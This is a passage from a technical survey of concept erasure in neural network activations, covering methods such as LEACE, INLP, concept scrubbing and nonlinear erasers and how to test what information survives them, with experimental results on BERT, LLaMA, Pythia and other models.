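Patching those 73 dimensions raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, closing 78.8% of the gap to the 66.0% reached with clean prompts. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions closed none of it. Tang and colleagues also tried to switch the model from one relation to another. This worked 58.8% of the time when they used the fitted subspace, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of equal size and 3.3% for one fitted to an unrelated task. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching 45 of 3,584 dimensions closed 83.7% of the gap. The result was weaker when the examples implied a choice between French and Spanish as the output language. In that case, patching 92 dimensions closed 40.5% of the gap, while patching the whole activation closed 72.0%.

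These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but it is less clear that the subspace encodes the task. Layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and the fitting procedure selects directions related to answer words. Labels for 34 relations would need at most 33 directions, so a 73-dimensional subspace has room for information about the answers themselves. However, activations projected onto the subspace cluster by relation and not by prompt format, which suggests that it does encode the relation. The rest of the activation also carries useful information. When Tang and colleagues added the effect of the examples to a prompt that had none, using only the dimensions outside the subspace, accuracy rose from 39% with one example to 58% with twelve. With twelve examples, the subspace alone gave about 66% and the full model 75%.

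Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, found a much larger subspace with a different method. They asked models to name objects from descriptions, such as "dried grape" for "raisin", and looked for combinations of coordinates that ordered the objects the same way across many layers. To choose the number of dimensions, they used a permutation test, which shuffled the objects separately in each layer 500 times and kept only dimensions that agreed across layers more strongly than 95% of the shuffled ones. In Llama-3.1-70B, the subspace had 1,180 dimensions out of 8,192.

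Patching this subspace around layer 40 restored 91% of the log-probability that the correct word lost when the descriptions in the examples were wrong, and 98% when the query itself was wrong. Random subspaces of the same size restored far less. Keeping only the subspace preserved performance across most layers. Deleting it at the most sensitive layers lowered the log-probability by more than 1, which cuts the probability to roughly a third, but performance didn't collapse. The model therefore uses the subspace but can partly work without it.

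Xu and colleagues also varied the rank from 64 to 2,048. The effect of patching kept growing beyond rank 1,180, although the larger subspace was less consistent across sets of examples. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, the permutation test selected 1,537 of 2,048 dimensions, and random subspaces often did as well or better. A random subspace of that size contains three quarters of an activation's squared length on average, so the comparison was very unlikely to show an advantage for the selected subspace.

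Grammatical number is the strongest case for a very low rank. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for directions along which activations vary a lot and to which the model's output is sensitive. In six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a single direction in a late layer controlled whether the model preferred singular or plural verbs. For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", reversing each activation along that direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

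Schiffman scored agreement by how often a plural prompt gave a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular prompt did, so 0.5 is chance. Keeping only the one direction gave a score of at least 0.91 in every model, and deleting it gave at most 0.25. A score well below chance means that the remaining activation still shifts the preference between singular and plural verbs, but usually towards the wrong one. Perhaps it reflects the other noun in the sentence, like "cabinets" above. So the direction controls the behaviour but doesn't contain all the information about number. A single direction is also less surprising for a two-way choice late in a network, where few nonlinear steps remain before the output.

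### Redundancy and circles

A model can perform a task using far fewer dimensions than one must delete to prevent it. Schiffman measured both numbers in six models for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". At the last token alone, a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions was enough to produce the right name and to reverse it, but deleting that subspace left the behaviour largely intact. Deleting a second subspace at the repeated name as well stopped the behaviour. In total, 6 to 51 dimensions were enough to perform the task, while stopping it required deleting 16 to 143. Even the larger figures are less than 5% of the activation's dimensions, so the behaviour is still low-rank.

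Redundancy can also grow during training. Schiffman trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 53, where sums wrap around to 0 after 52. The models learned to represent numbers as positions on circles and to add them by rotation. One circle, which takes up two dimensions, is enough in principle. With continued training, the subspace that the task used grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed stable, and almost all the growth was in the number that had to be deleted to prevent the models from doing the task.

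The cause was weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. Suppose a model needs a total signal of 1. The penalty is 1² = 1 for a single circle of strength 1, but only 4 × (¼)² = ¼ for four circles of strength ¼, so weight decay pushes the model to spread the signal across many circles. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the models had learned the task, the subspace stayed compact.

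This example also shows that a concept laid out on circles can occupy far fewer dimensions than the rank bound allows, or all of them. With 53 possible answers, the bound is 52. If a model uses one circle, all 53 class means lie in a plane and Σ_XZ has rank 2. If it uses all 26 circles that the arithmetic allows, the means span all 52 dimensions, though the labels and accuracy are the same.

### When the activations are low-dimensional themselves

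A small subspace can look more remarkable than it is, because activations vary more in some directions than in others. In the embeddings that Kiepura and colleagues used, the top 18 to 23 of the 384 principal components carried between 30% and 42% of the variance. If the variance were spread evenly, they would carry about 5% or 6%. A subspace with 5% of the dimensions may therefore hold a large share of everything the network represents, including many concepts unrelated to the one it was fitted to.

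A random subspace of equal size is a weak control because patching it changes almost nothing and is nearly certain to fail. On average, a random subspace of r dimensions out of d contains only r/d of the squared length of any given vector, which is 1.8% for 73 dimensions out of 4,096. The subspace that Tang and colleagues fitted to an unrelated task is a more demanding control because it also consists of directions related to answer words.

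The Swiss court decisions show how much the choice of control matters. Erasers based on 40 to 43 random directions left a linear AUROC for language of 0.781. Deleting the top 22 or 23 principal components, which moves the embeddings about as far, left 0.600. LEACE with the true labels left 0.577. Compared with random directions, the principal components look like a language subspace, even though they were chosen without language labels. A fair control should therefore match both the number of dimensions and the amount of variance or movement.

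### Choosing and reporting a rank

When the classes are fixed and the aim is to stop linear classifiers, the eraser should remove exactly the directions that Σ_XZ spans, so there is no rank to choose. Removing more does damage that the guarantee doesn't require. On the Swiss decisions, a document's translation was among its ten nearest texts 96.9% of the time after LEACE removed two directions, but only 88.2% of the time after 22 or 23 principal components were deleted.

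Researchers have to choose the number of dimensions when the list of classes is open, when the concept has many coordinates, or when the aim is to find what a model uses. A fixed cutoff is then only a convention. The 98% rule that Tang and colleagues used gave 69 dimensions with a small estimation sample and 61 or 62 with larger ones. A better method is to test a range of ranks on inputs, and if possible classes, that were not used in fitting, and to choose the smallest rank that brings leakage below a preset level. Interference sets an upper limit on the rank, and tests for it should include tasks unrelated to the erasure. When Kiepura and colleagues applied erasers with 32 directions to five new legal search tasks, ranking quality fell by between 0.007 and 0.020 on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasers that removed few directions generally had small effects.

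For a claim about what a model uses, the report should give two ranks, the smallest that preserves the behaviour and the smallest whose deletion stops it. For any rank, readers also need:

- the model, layer and token position, and the size of the activation
- the labels, the number of classes and the number of samples
- the method, and the rule or threshold that set the rank
- retention and leakage on new data, next to the figures for the full activation and for guessing
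- results for a control with the same rank and similar variance
- the number of principal components that hold most of the variance, such as 95%.

At layer 11 of HuBERT, 40 directions fitted with LEACE to 1,172 speakers identify 40 new speakers with 60.9% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the full 768-dimensional activation and 2.7% for guessing. Deleting those directions still leaves 39.7% accuracy, so saying that speaker identity has rank 40 would hide the fact that much of the concept lies outside them.

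## Applying erasure inside a language model

After erasing a concept from stored activations, researchers usually train a new classifier on the result. An eraser can also edit the activations at one layer while the network runs. The remaining layers, with their weights unchanged, then compute the output from the edited activations. A change in the output gives evidence that a probe can't provide about how the network uses the concept.

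### Inferring use from erasure

In amnesic probing, a drop in performance after erasure suggests that the model was using the erased property. But almost any edit makes a model somewhat worse, so Elazar and colleagues compare the erasure with deleting the same number of random directions. If erasing the property does more harm, they conclude that the erased directions mattered for the task. Otherwise, they find no evidence that the model used the property.

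A larger drop still doesn't show that the property itself mattered, because the eraser also removes whatever correlates with it. For example, a word's position in a sentence correlates with its grammatical role. Elazar and colleagues therefore give the model the correct labels back. They attach 32 numbers encoding the label to each edited activation and train the output layer to use them. If accuracy recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the loss; otherwise, the eraser removed something else as well. This test is lenient because the retrained output layer can also learn to compensate for other damage.

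A concept's readability and the model's behaviour can each change without the other. Across six linguistic properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a probe could predict a property and how much the model's performance fell when the property was removed. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) analyses edits that shrink some directions without deleting them. A newly fitted linear classifier can undo the shrinking by enlarging its weights, so the concept stays as readable as before. The network's frozen layers can't adjust their weights, so their output may change even though no information has been lost. An amnesic experiment therefore needs both a new probe to confirm the erasure and a measure of behaviour.

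### Part of speech in BERT

The original experiment used INLP on BERT's final activations. For coarse part-of-speech tags, INLP harmed word prediction far more than random deletion did. The comparison was less informative for other properties. To remove each word's grammatical relation, such as subject or object, INLP deleted 738 of 768 directions. This lowered word-prediction accuracy to 7.1%, but deleting 738 random directions also lowered it, to 12.3%.

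*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment with three erasers. The table shows word-prediction accuracy after each edit, compared with 94.1% before editing.

| Property removed | INLP | Random, matched to INLP | Mean projection | LEACE | Random, matched to LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 labels) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
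| Fine part of speech (45 labels) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech (12 labels) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, random deletion did more harm than INLP, so by the rule above INLP gave no evidence that BERT uses those properties. The comparison was hardly fair, because INLP's rounds produced 779 directions for grammatical relations and 765 for fine part of speech, and that many random directions span all or nearly all of a 768-dimensional space. LEACE and mean projection removed at most 45 directions, and erasing a property with either method always did more harm than the random control.

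These results support the earlier conclusion that BERT uses part of speech, but they greatly reduce the size of the effect. Removing the coarse tags with LEACE cost 4 percentage points, compared with 32 in the original experiment and 21 when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran INLP. Most of INLP's effect was therefore damage that erasing the tags doesn't require. The restored-labels test agrees. With the correct grammatical relations added back, accuracy reached 96.6% after LEACE and 87.1% after INLP. (Accuracy can exceed the original 94.1% because the labels themselves help to identify words.)

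The remaining effect fell mostly on function words. LEACE lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points for determiners, such as "the", and by 50 points for pronouns. Accuracy was unchanged for verbs and rose slightly for nouns. The samples seem to have been small, perhaps 34 determiners, so the exact figures are unreliable. The pattern makes sense, however, because grammar narrows the choice of a determiner far more than the choice of a noun.

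The choice of eraser also changed the layers at which part of speech appeared to matter most. *LEACE* repeated amnesic probing at each of BERT's layers, with 18 tags. INLP, which deleted 360 dimensions, had its greatest effect on word prediction at layer 6. LEACE, which deleted only 17, had a mild effect until layer 8 and its greatest effect at layer 11. Because INLP deleted nearly half of the activation's dimensions, its peak can't be attributed to part of speech and is no longer good evidence that part of speech matters most at layer 6.

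*LEACE* concludes that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. That is plausible, but the effect of a single-layer edit could also grow with depth even if every layer used part of speech equally. BERT has 12 layers, so an edit at layer 3 leaves nine later layers that can recover the concept, while an edit at layer 11 leaves one.

### How a concept returns at later layers

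An eraser such as LEACE removes what a linear classifier can read, but the next layer of the network is nonlinear and can make the concept linearly readable again. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Nouns lie at (1, 1) and (−1, 1), verbs lie at (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and all four points are equally likely. The class means differ only in the second coordinate, which has no covariance with the first, so LEACE sets it to zero. Nouns are now at (±1, 0) and verbs at (±3, 0). Both classes have mean zero, so the concept is linearly guarded. But if the next layer computes the absolute value of the first coordinate, which takes only two simple neurons, every noun gets 1 and every verb gets 3, and a linear probe at that layer can tell them apart perfectly.

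Attention can also restore an erased concept, because it combines information from different tokens. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of recovery in AION-1, a transformer that takes brightness measurements and images of galaxies. Astronomers can use it to predict redshift, the stretching of light that indicates how far away a galaxy is. The researchers used LEACE to erase spatial extent, a measure of how widely a galaxy's light is spread, from the output of the first of 12 blocks, then fitted new linear probes at every later stage. As a control, they fitted the same kind of eraser to shuffled labels. The table gives R², the share of variance that a probe explains.

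| Stage | Extent, no edit | Extent, erased | Redshift, no edit | Redshift, extent erased | Redshift, shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 | 0.819 |
| After attention in block 2 | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 | 0.823 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 | 0.908 |

Spatial extent was almost fully readable again after a single attention step. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues fitted the eraser on each galaxy's average activation over all its tokens, then applied it to every token. The guarantee therefore covers only an average that gives all tokens equal weight. Attention weights tokens unequally, and the resulting average can still vary with spatial extent. The experiment doesn't show whether the network recomputed the erased representation or formed a different one.

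Redshift did not recover as well. Its probe had nearly recovered after block 2's attention, but by the end of the encoder it had lost 0.054, compared with 0.011 for the shuffled control. A successful erasure should cause some of this loss, because the model uses spatial extent to predict redshift. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each galaxy's image with a compact blob of the same brightness, the R² of the model's redshift predictions fell from 0.931 to 0.556. The erasure experiment can't separate this expected loss from collateral damage.

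A null result after erasure at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept. A similar caution applies to deleting components. In the same study, one attention head in the first block encoded spatial extent better than any other, but disabling it changed the R² for redshift by less than 0.001. The other eleven heads together still encoded spatial extent about as well as that head did alone.

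### Concept scrubbing

If a concept can return after one edit, the obvious response is to erase it at every layer. INLP removes too much for this. According to *LEACE*, using it at several layers of a transformer reduces the output to gibberish. LEACE removes few enough directions to make the approach practical, and the paper calls the procedure concept scrubbing:

1. Run a labelled set of texts through the embedding step to get the inputs to the first layer.
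2. Fit a LEACE eraser to those activations and their labels, and store it.
3. Apply the eraser to the same activations.
4. Run the next layer on the erased activations.
5. Fit a new eraser to what that layer produces, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

Each eraser needs to be fitted with the earlier ones switched on, because each edit changes what later layers receive. Fitting them all to the unedited model would be simpler, but it can leave the concept linearly detectable. Suppose the layer after the noun and verb example outputs (|x₁|, x₂). In the unedited model, its output is (1, 1) for nouns and (3, −1) for verbs, and an eraser fitted to those points deletes the direction (−1, 1). Once the earlier layer has been scrubbed, the outputs become (1, 0) for nouns and (3, 0) for verbs. The old eraser moves them to (1.5, −0.5) and (2.5, 0.5), which a linear classifier can still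 tell apart. An eraser fitted to the new points moves both to (2, 0).

Fitting in sequence also means either storing every text's activations between layers or recomputing them. Storing them took up to 500 gigabytes in the experiments in *LEACE*. If they are recomputed, the computation grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Scrubbing part of speech from LLaMA and Pythia

*LEACE* scrubbed part of speech from three of Meta's LLaMA models and four of EleutherAI's Pythia models, all of which predict each token from those before it. The erasers acted on the input to each transformer block, just after the step that normalises its scale. A tagging program labelled about 4.2 million tokens for fitting the erasers, and the evaluation used another 4.2 million. The control erased a random subspace of the same rank at every layer, using a new subspace for each batch of text.

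The results are in bits per byte, the average number of binary digits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. Lower scores are better. The last column is the score for predicting tokens from their overall frequency, without using the context.

| Model | No edit | Random | LEACE | Full-rank SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
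| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, the rise from 0.69 to 1.73 means the typical probability the model gave to the correct byte fell from about 62% to 30%. With SAL, it fell to about 11%. *LEACE* cites this gap as evidence that LEACE is more "surgical", and notes that using SAL alone would have overestimated how much the models rely on part of speech.

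The comparison supports that claim. Both methods remove all the linear information about the tags, yet SAL raised LLaMA 7B's score by 2.55 bits and LEACE by 1.04, so at least 1.5 bits of SAL's increase was unnecessary for erasing the concept. Part of the difference may be due to the SAL baseline's lack of a constant term, which meant it also moved the mean activation, rather than to LEACE's oblique projection.

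The same reasoning counts against taking the LEACE figures at face value. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a predictor that ignores context. Losing part-of-speech information alone can't explain this, because a predictor with no grammatical information could still use token frequencies. The scrubbed models must have been malfunctioning, probably because their layers were receiving activations unlike those they had been trained on. LEACE makes the smallest possible change at each layer, given the edits before it, but the procedure doesn't limit the combined effect of dozens of edits on the output.

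Part of speech is also an unusually broad concept. Every word has a tag, and the tag correlates with how common the word is, how long it is and which words can follow it. Making the average activation the same for every tag removes some of the information about these properties. The size of the loss therefore doesn't measure reliance on grammar alone. The scrubbing experiments did not include a restored-labels test, which might have helped separate reliance on grammar from reliance on the correlated properties.

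The random control does not settle the question either, because it has the weakness described in the previous section: 17 random directions hold only about 0.4% of the squared length of a LLaMA 7B activation. To show that the loss depends on part of speech in particular, a control would need to remove equally prominent directions fitted to another concept.

### Scrubbing narrower concepts

*LEACE* called for tests on much narrower concepts. Kumon and Yanaka (2025) ran one in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, using a small transformer they trained from scratch to translate artificial English sentences into Japanese. In the training data, phrases such as "on the table" described only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". The test sentences attached such phrases to indirect objects, as in "The friend gave the girl in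 the room a hat".

The whole model translated 47.0% of these new sentences exactly. Kumon and Yanaka switched off some of its weights and found a subnetwork that translated 91.4%. Its accuracy fell to almost zero when they scrubbed all information about where phrases begin and end, but fell much less when they scrubbed only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects. The subnetwork therefore depends on syntax, but it gets many of the new sentences right without the specific syntactic information that a general rule would need.

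In a variant where the phrase described the subject, scrubbing information about direct objects improved accuracy. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork had relied too heavily on the pattern in its training data. An improvement is easier to interpret than a loss, because unintended damage to other information seldom makes a model better at its task.

They also tested whether scrubbing damaged an unrelated ability. A linear probe translated individual content words from the encoder's final activations, which requires no syntax. It got every word in a sentence right 90.1% of the time before scrubbing, 88.8% after they removed phrase boundaries, and 90.0% after they removed grammatical relations. The largest drop was in the subnetwork for subject phrases, from 88.0% to 81.2%. So a narrow edit to a small model can leave unrelated abilities mostly intact.

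Their check for leakage was weaker. After scrubbing, probes almost never labelled every word in a sentence correctly (at most 9.7% of the time). But a probe that labels each word correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, gets a ten-word sentence entirely right only about 3% of the time, so considerable linear information could remain undetected.

### Erasure as an estimate of a concept's effect

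Researchers use amnesic probing to test whether a concept matters. Some also use erasure to estimate how much it matters for a particular prediction, by comparing the model's output before and after the edit. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates against known answers. They specified a causal model of how concepts such as symptoms and diseases influence one another, and had GPT-4o turn each set of concept values into a realistic text. To find a symptom's effect, they changed its value, updated the concepts it influences, and generated the text again with everything else fixed. The resulting change in a classifier's prediction is the reference effect that an explanation method has to estimate.

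They scored each method in two ways. Error distance measures how far the estimated effects lie from the reference effects, with zero as a perfect score. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly judges which of two concept changes has the larger effect. These are the scores for predicting diseases from patients' descriptions:

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
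| LEACE | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Rewriting the text with a language model | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| Best matching method | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The matching method looks for real examples that resemble the original text but have the other value of the concept. LEACE did far worse, ordering individual effects no better than random guessing, which would be right about half the time. It did better at ranking symptoms by their overall importance. For one classifier, two of the three symptoms it ranked highest were among the true top three.

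Part of the explanation may be that erasing a symptom doesn't set it to "absent". LEACE moves the average activation of patients with the symptom to the average for all patients, some of whom have it. Suppose a model's prediction is linear in its activations, and that symptom A raises the prediction by 0.30 on average while symptom B raises it by 0.20. If half the patients have A, erasing A lowers the average prediction for those patients by only 0.15. If a tenth have B, erasing B lowers it by 0.18 for them. The estimates then rank B above A, even though A has the larger effect. Erasing a symptom also moves the average activation of patients who don't have it part of the way towards that of patients who do.

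For other concepts, "absent" has no clear meaning. Toker and colleagues applied LEACE only to the disease data because a symptom can be missing, whereas a job applicant's gender or race changes from one value to another. Erasure can still show whether a classifier's decisions depend on gender, because it tests what the classifier does without that information, but it can't predict what the classifier would have decided about the same person with a different gender. Predicting that requires an edit towards a specific value, such as a shift from one class mean to the other.

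### Erasure during training

All these experiments edit a network after training, when it can't adapt to the change. *LEACE* proposes building concept scrubbing into pretraining or fine-tuning, so that a model learns to do its task without a given concept. It leaves open whether gradient descent would get around this by encoding the concept nonlinearly. An eraser fitted only once would not be enough, because training can move the concept into directions that the eraser doesn't delete. Refitting the eraser throughout training would fix this, but the model could still encode the concept nonlinearly.

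In a related experiment in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, Quirke and Belrose (2025) applied LEACE to the pixels of image datasets, so that every class had the same average image, and then trained networks to predict the erased classes. They erased the concept from the training data rather than between layers. Training also pushed their networks directly to recover the concept, whereas it would push a language model under scrubbing to do so only as far as the concept helped predict text.

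Removing linear information makes a concept harder for a network to learn, sometimes only slightly, but doesn't prevent the network from learning it. Quirke and Belrose measured difficulty by the area under the learning curve, which adds up a network's errors as the amount of training data grows. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, LEACE increased this measure by 19% for a simple feedforward network, 10% for a modern vision transformer and 2% for a modern convolutional network. These figures are for data with every pixel value rescaled to the same mean and variance. The slowdown varied little with the networks' width or depth.

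Stronger erasure sometimes made learning easier. Quirke and Belrose also derived QLEACE, which makes the means and covariances equal across classes. It increased the difficulty by 60% for the simple network but reduced it by 67% for the convolutional one. Like oracle LEACE, QLEACE uses each input's true label, so it can add information about that label. After about 16 passes through the data, the loss of the more sophisticated networks dropped sharply, and they eventually predicted the classes better than networks trained on the original images. Ordinary LEACE is safer to use in training because it edits every input in the same way.

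## Testing what survives erasure

Suppose an activation is a single number x and there are two equally common classes. In both, x is normally distributed with mean zero, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first class and 3 in the second. Because the class means are equal, LEACE changes nothing, and no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. But values far from zero mostly come from the second class. A rule that assigns x to the second class when |x| is above about 1.57, where the two densities cross (x² = (9/4) ln 3), and to the first class otherwise is right for 88% of the first class and 60% of the second, or 74% overall.

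### How a concept leaks

Small differences in spread add up across coordinates. If the second class had a standard deviation of 1.1, the best threshold on |x| would classify only 52% of examples correctly. With 100 such independent coordinates, a threshold on the sum of their squares would classify about 75% correctly.

A classifier that uses squares and products of coordinates is a linear classifier with extra inputs, so the theory of linear guardedness also applies to it. Quirke and Belrose prove that if the average of every product of up to N coordinates is the same in all classes, no polynomial classifier of degree N can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. The converse also holds for cross-entropy. The case N = 1 is linear guardedness, and the case N = 2 requires the classes to have equal means and covariances.

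Even if the classes also have equal covariances, a classifier may still be able to recover the label. Suppose three coordinates are each 1 or −1 at random and the label is the sign of their product. Any two coordinates have the same joint distribution in both classes, so only a classifier that combines all three can recover the label. Matching higher-order moments across the classes soon becomes impractical, because an activation of 768 numbers has about 295,000 distinct second-order products and 76 million third-order ones.

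A concept can also leak through a chain of linear classifiers, because converting a classifier's linear scores into probabilities or a decision is a nonlinear step. Earlier work overlooked this step and assumed that a linear layer, such as the output layer of a language model, could not recover a linearly erased concept. Ravfogel and colleagues identified the flaw and gave an example in which one class occupies the upper-right and lower-left quadrants of a plane and the other class occupies the remaining two. The points can be arranged so that the class means coincide. A four-way linear classifier with weights (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) can still identify the quadrant of every point, and a second linear classifier can predict the class from its output.

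Ravfogel and colleagues proved that this can't happen when the first classifier has only two possible answers, under a simplified model in which predicted probabilities take just two values. They also used R-LACE to erase gender from BERT's activations for biographies, and trained chains of two classifiers to recover it. When the first classifier had four to eight possible answers, the chain recovered gender almost perfectly. Because those answers were arbitrary categories learned to reveal gender, the result shows what a classifier with 28 professions could leak. One that isn't trained to reveal gender may leak much less.

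Finally, because of sampling error, even a single linear probe can recover a little of the concept from new data. This is why linear probes in the Edinburgh measurements still identified gender slightly better than guessing after LEACE.

### A test protocol

A probe's failure to detect a concept is evidence of erasure only if the probe would likely have detected the concept had it still been present. The following protocol guards against the most common mistakes.

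1. Divide the data into three parts with no overlap. Fit the eraser on one part, train the probes on another (a linear probe can't learn anything from the eraser's own data), and measure their accuracy on the third. Settings such as the number of erasure rounds also have to be chosen without looking at the third part.

2. Train new probes of several kinds. A linear probe detects sampling error, and a probe given squares and products of coordinates also detects differences in covariance. Neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers can find other structure. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a network with five hidden layers, train it three times from different starting points, and report the highest accuracy as the leakage.

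3. Compare each probe with the accuracy of always guessing the most common class (the floor) and with the same kind of probe trained on unedited activations. For rare attributes, add a measure such as AUROC. If 2% of photographs show a bald person, a probe that never predicts baldness is 98% accurate. Report the loss as well as the accuracy, since the two can disagree. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.501 is never wrong, but its cross-entropy is barely lower than that of a constant guess.

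4. Measure the damage to control concepts, including some that correlate with the erased concept. For each of 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, Avitan and colleagues used the five most correlated and the five least correlated of the other attributes. The controls most correlated with being male include wearing lipstick and having no beard.

5. Test for dependence without a classifier. A permutation test computes a measure of dependence between the erased activations and the labels, then repeats the calculation with the labels shuffled. If the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, some information about the concept probably remains.

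### Matching the covariances

In the opening example, the obvious repair is to give both classes the same spread. Quadratic LEACE (QLEACE) does this with the smallest possible mean squared change. If class j has frequency pⱼ, mean μⱼ and covariance matrix Σⱼ, QLEACE replaces each activation x in that class with

Σⱼ^(−1/2) (Σⱼ^(1/2) S Σⱼ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σⱼ^(−1/2) (x − μⱼ) + μ,

where μ is the overall mean. The common covariance S is the solution of

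S = p₁(S^(1/2) Σ₁ S^(1/2))^(1/2) + … + pₖ(S^(1/2) Σₖ S^(1/2))^(1/2).

With a single coordinate, this makes the common standard deviation the average of the class standard deviations, which is 2 in the example. Numbers in the first class double, numbers in the second shrink by a third, and the mean squared change is 1. Both classes then have the same normal distribution, so no classifier of any kind can tell them apart.

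Real activations are not exactly normally distributed, so editing each class differently can reveal the label. For example, pixel values lie between 0 and 255, so every image is a point inside a box. QLEACE reshapes this box differently for each class, and a powerful network can learn to recognise the shapes. This is why QLEACE eventually helped some networks in the training experiments predict the classes it was meant to hide.

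Quirke and Belrose tried two alternatives that avoid this problem. One applies LEACE and then repeatedly deletes the direction in which any class's covariance differs most from the average. It applies the same transformation to every input, so it can't add information, but some differences in covariance remain. The other adjusts the images directly by numerical optimisation and doesn't produce an eraser that works on new inputs. On some datasets, convolutional networks learned more easily from images edited with these methods than with LEACE. Quirke and Belrose conclude that the known quadratic methods are unreliable.

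Avitan and colleagues use a simpler method called covariance matching. It first applies LEACE, then finds the two directions in which the variances of the two classes differ most and deletes both. In the opening example, it would delete x entirely. The combined edit is still a linear eraser, but it can prevent some nonlinear probes from detecting the concept.

### Measuring every kind of dependence

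Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, use a measure that covers all orders at once. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) replaces the covariance between coordinates and labels with the covariances between a large family of smooth functions of the activation and functions of the label, and adds up their squared strengths. The estimate from n samples is

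(1/n²) trace(K C L C),

where K contains the similarity of every pair of activations, L contains the similarity of every pair of labels, and C is a matrix that subtracts averages. HSIC is large when inputs with similar activations tend to have the same label. If similarity falls off with distance in a suitable way, such as along a bell curve, the true HSIC is zero only when the activation and the label are independent. In the opening example the covariance is zero, but HSIC is positive because most numbers near zero belong to the same class.

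Earlier kernel methods mapped activations to a set of nonlinear features and erased the concept linearly from those. This protects only against classifiers that are linear in the same features. Akbari and colleagues instead train a neural network, the encoder, to produce an output that is independent of the concept. Their method, Obliviator, repeats two steps:

- It trains the encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept. The training also keeps the HSIC high between the output and the original activation, the previous round's output and, if available, the labels of a task worth protecting.
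- It finds functions of the output that covary strongly with the things worth keeping and have no covariance with the concept. These functions become the input to the next round.

The result may contain more or fewer numbers than the original activation. If it does, it can't be put back into the network, as Avitan and colleagues point out.

### Staying near natural activations

MANCE, which Avitan and colleagues introduced in July 2026, keeps the original number of dimensions and tries to limit damage by controlling where each activation moves. Its premise is that natural activations lie in a thin, curved region of the space, called a manifold. Avitan and colleagues estimated that the activations in their sycophancy data vary locally in only 34 to 53 dimensions, far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of numbers in each activation. Moving an activation out of this region may destroy information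 that the edit was not explicitly designed to preserve.

The method runs for 60 rounds and trains a new nonlinear probe for the concept every eight rounds. In each round, it computes the probe's gradient at every activation, the direction in which the probe's prediction changes fastest. It then finds the nearest unedited activations and the main directions in which they vary, and keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, giving more weight to those with more variation. It moves the activation along the resulting direction by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. MANCE+ applies LEACE before the first round, and MANCE++ applies LEACE and covariance matching.

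### MANCE compared with other erasers

Avitan and colleagues compared the methods in 39 language settings, combining 13 models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters with three concepts. They took activations from each model's middle layer. Each concept had a control: the answer a person prefers for sycophancy, profession for gender, and helpfulness for the safety of a response.

Leakage is the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus the floor, in percentage points. A damage budget limited how far accuracy on the control concept could fall. For methods with several rounds, the reported result comes from the round with the least leakage within the budget. The table gives the average leakage and, in brackets, how many of the settings that the method kept within budget had probe accuracy within half a point of the floor. IGBP is an older method that repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves activations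 towards its decision boundary.

| Eraser | 1-point budget | 3-point budget | 5-point budget | 10-point budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 (5 of 38) | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 18.6 (5 of 39) | 18.6 (5 of 39) |
| LEACE and covariance matching | 9.6 (12 of 30) | 8.9 (16 of 38) | 8.9 (16 of 38) | 8.9 (16 of 39) |
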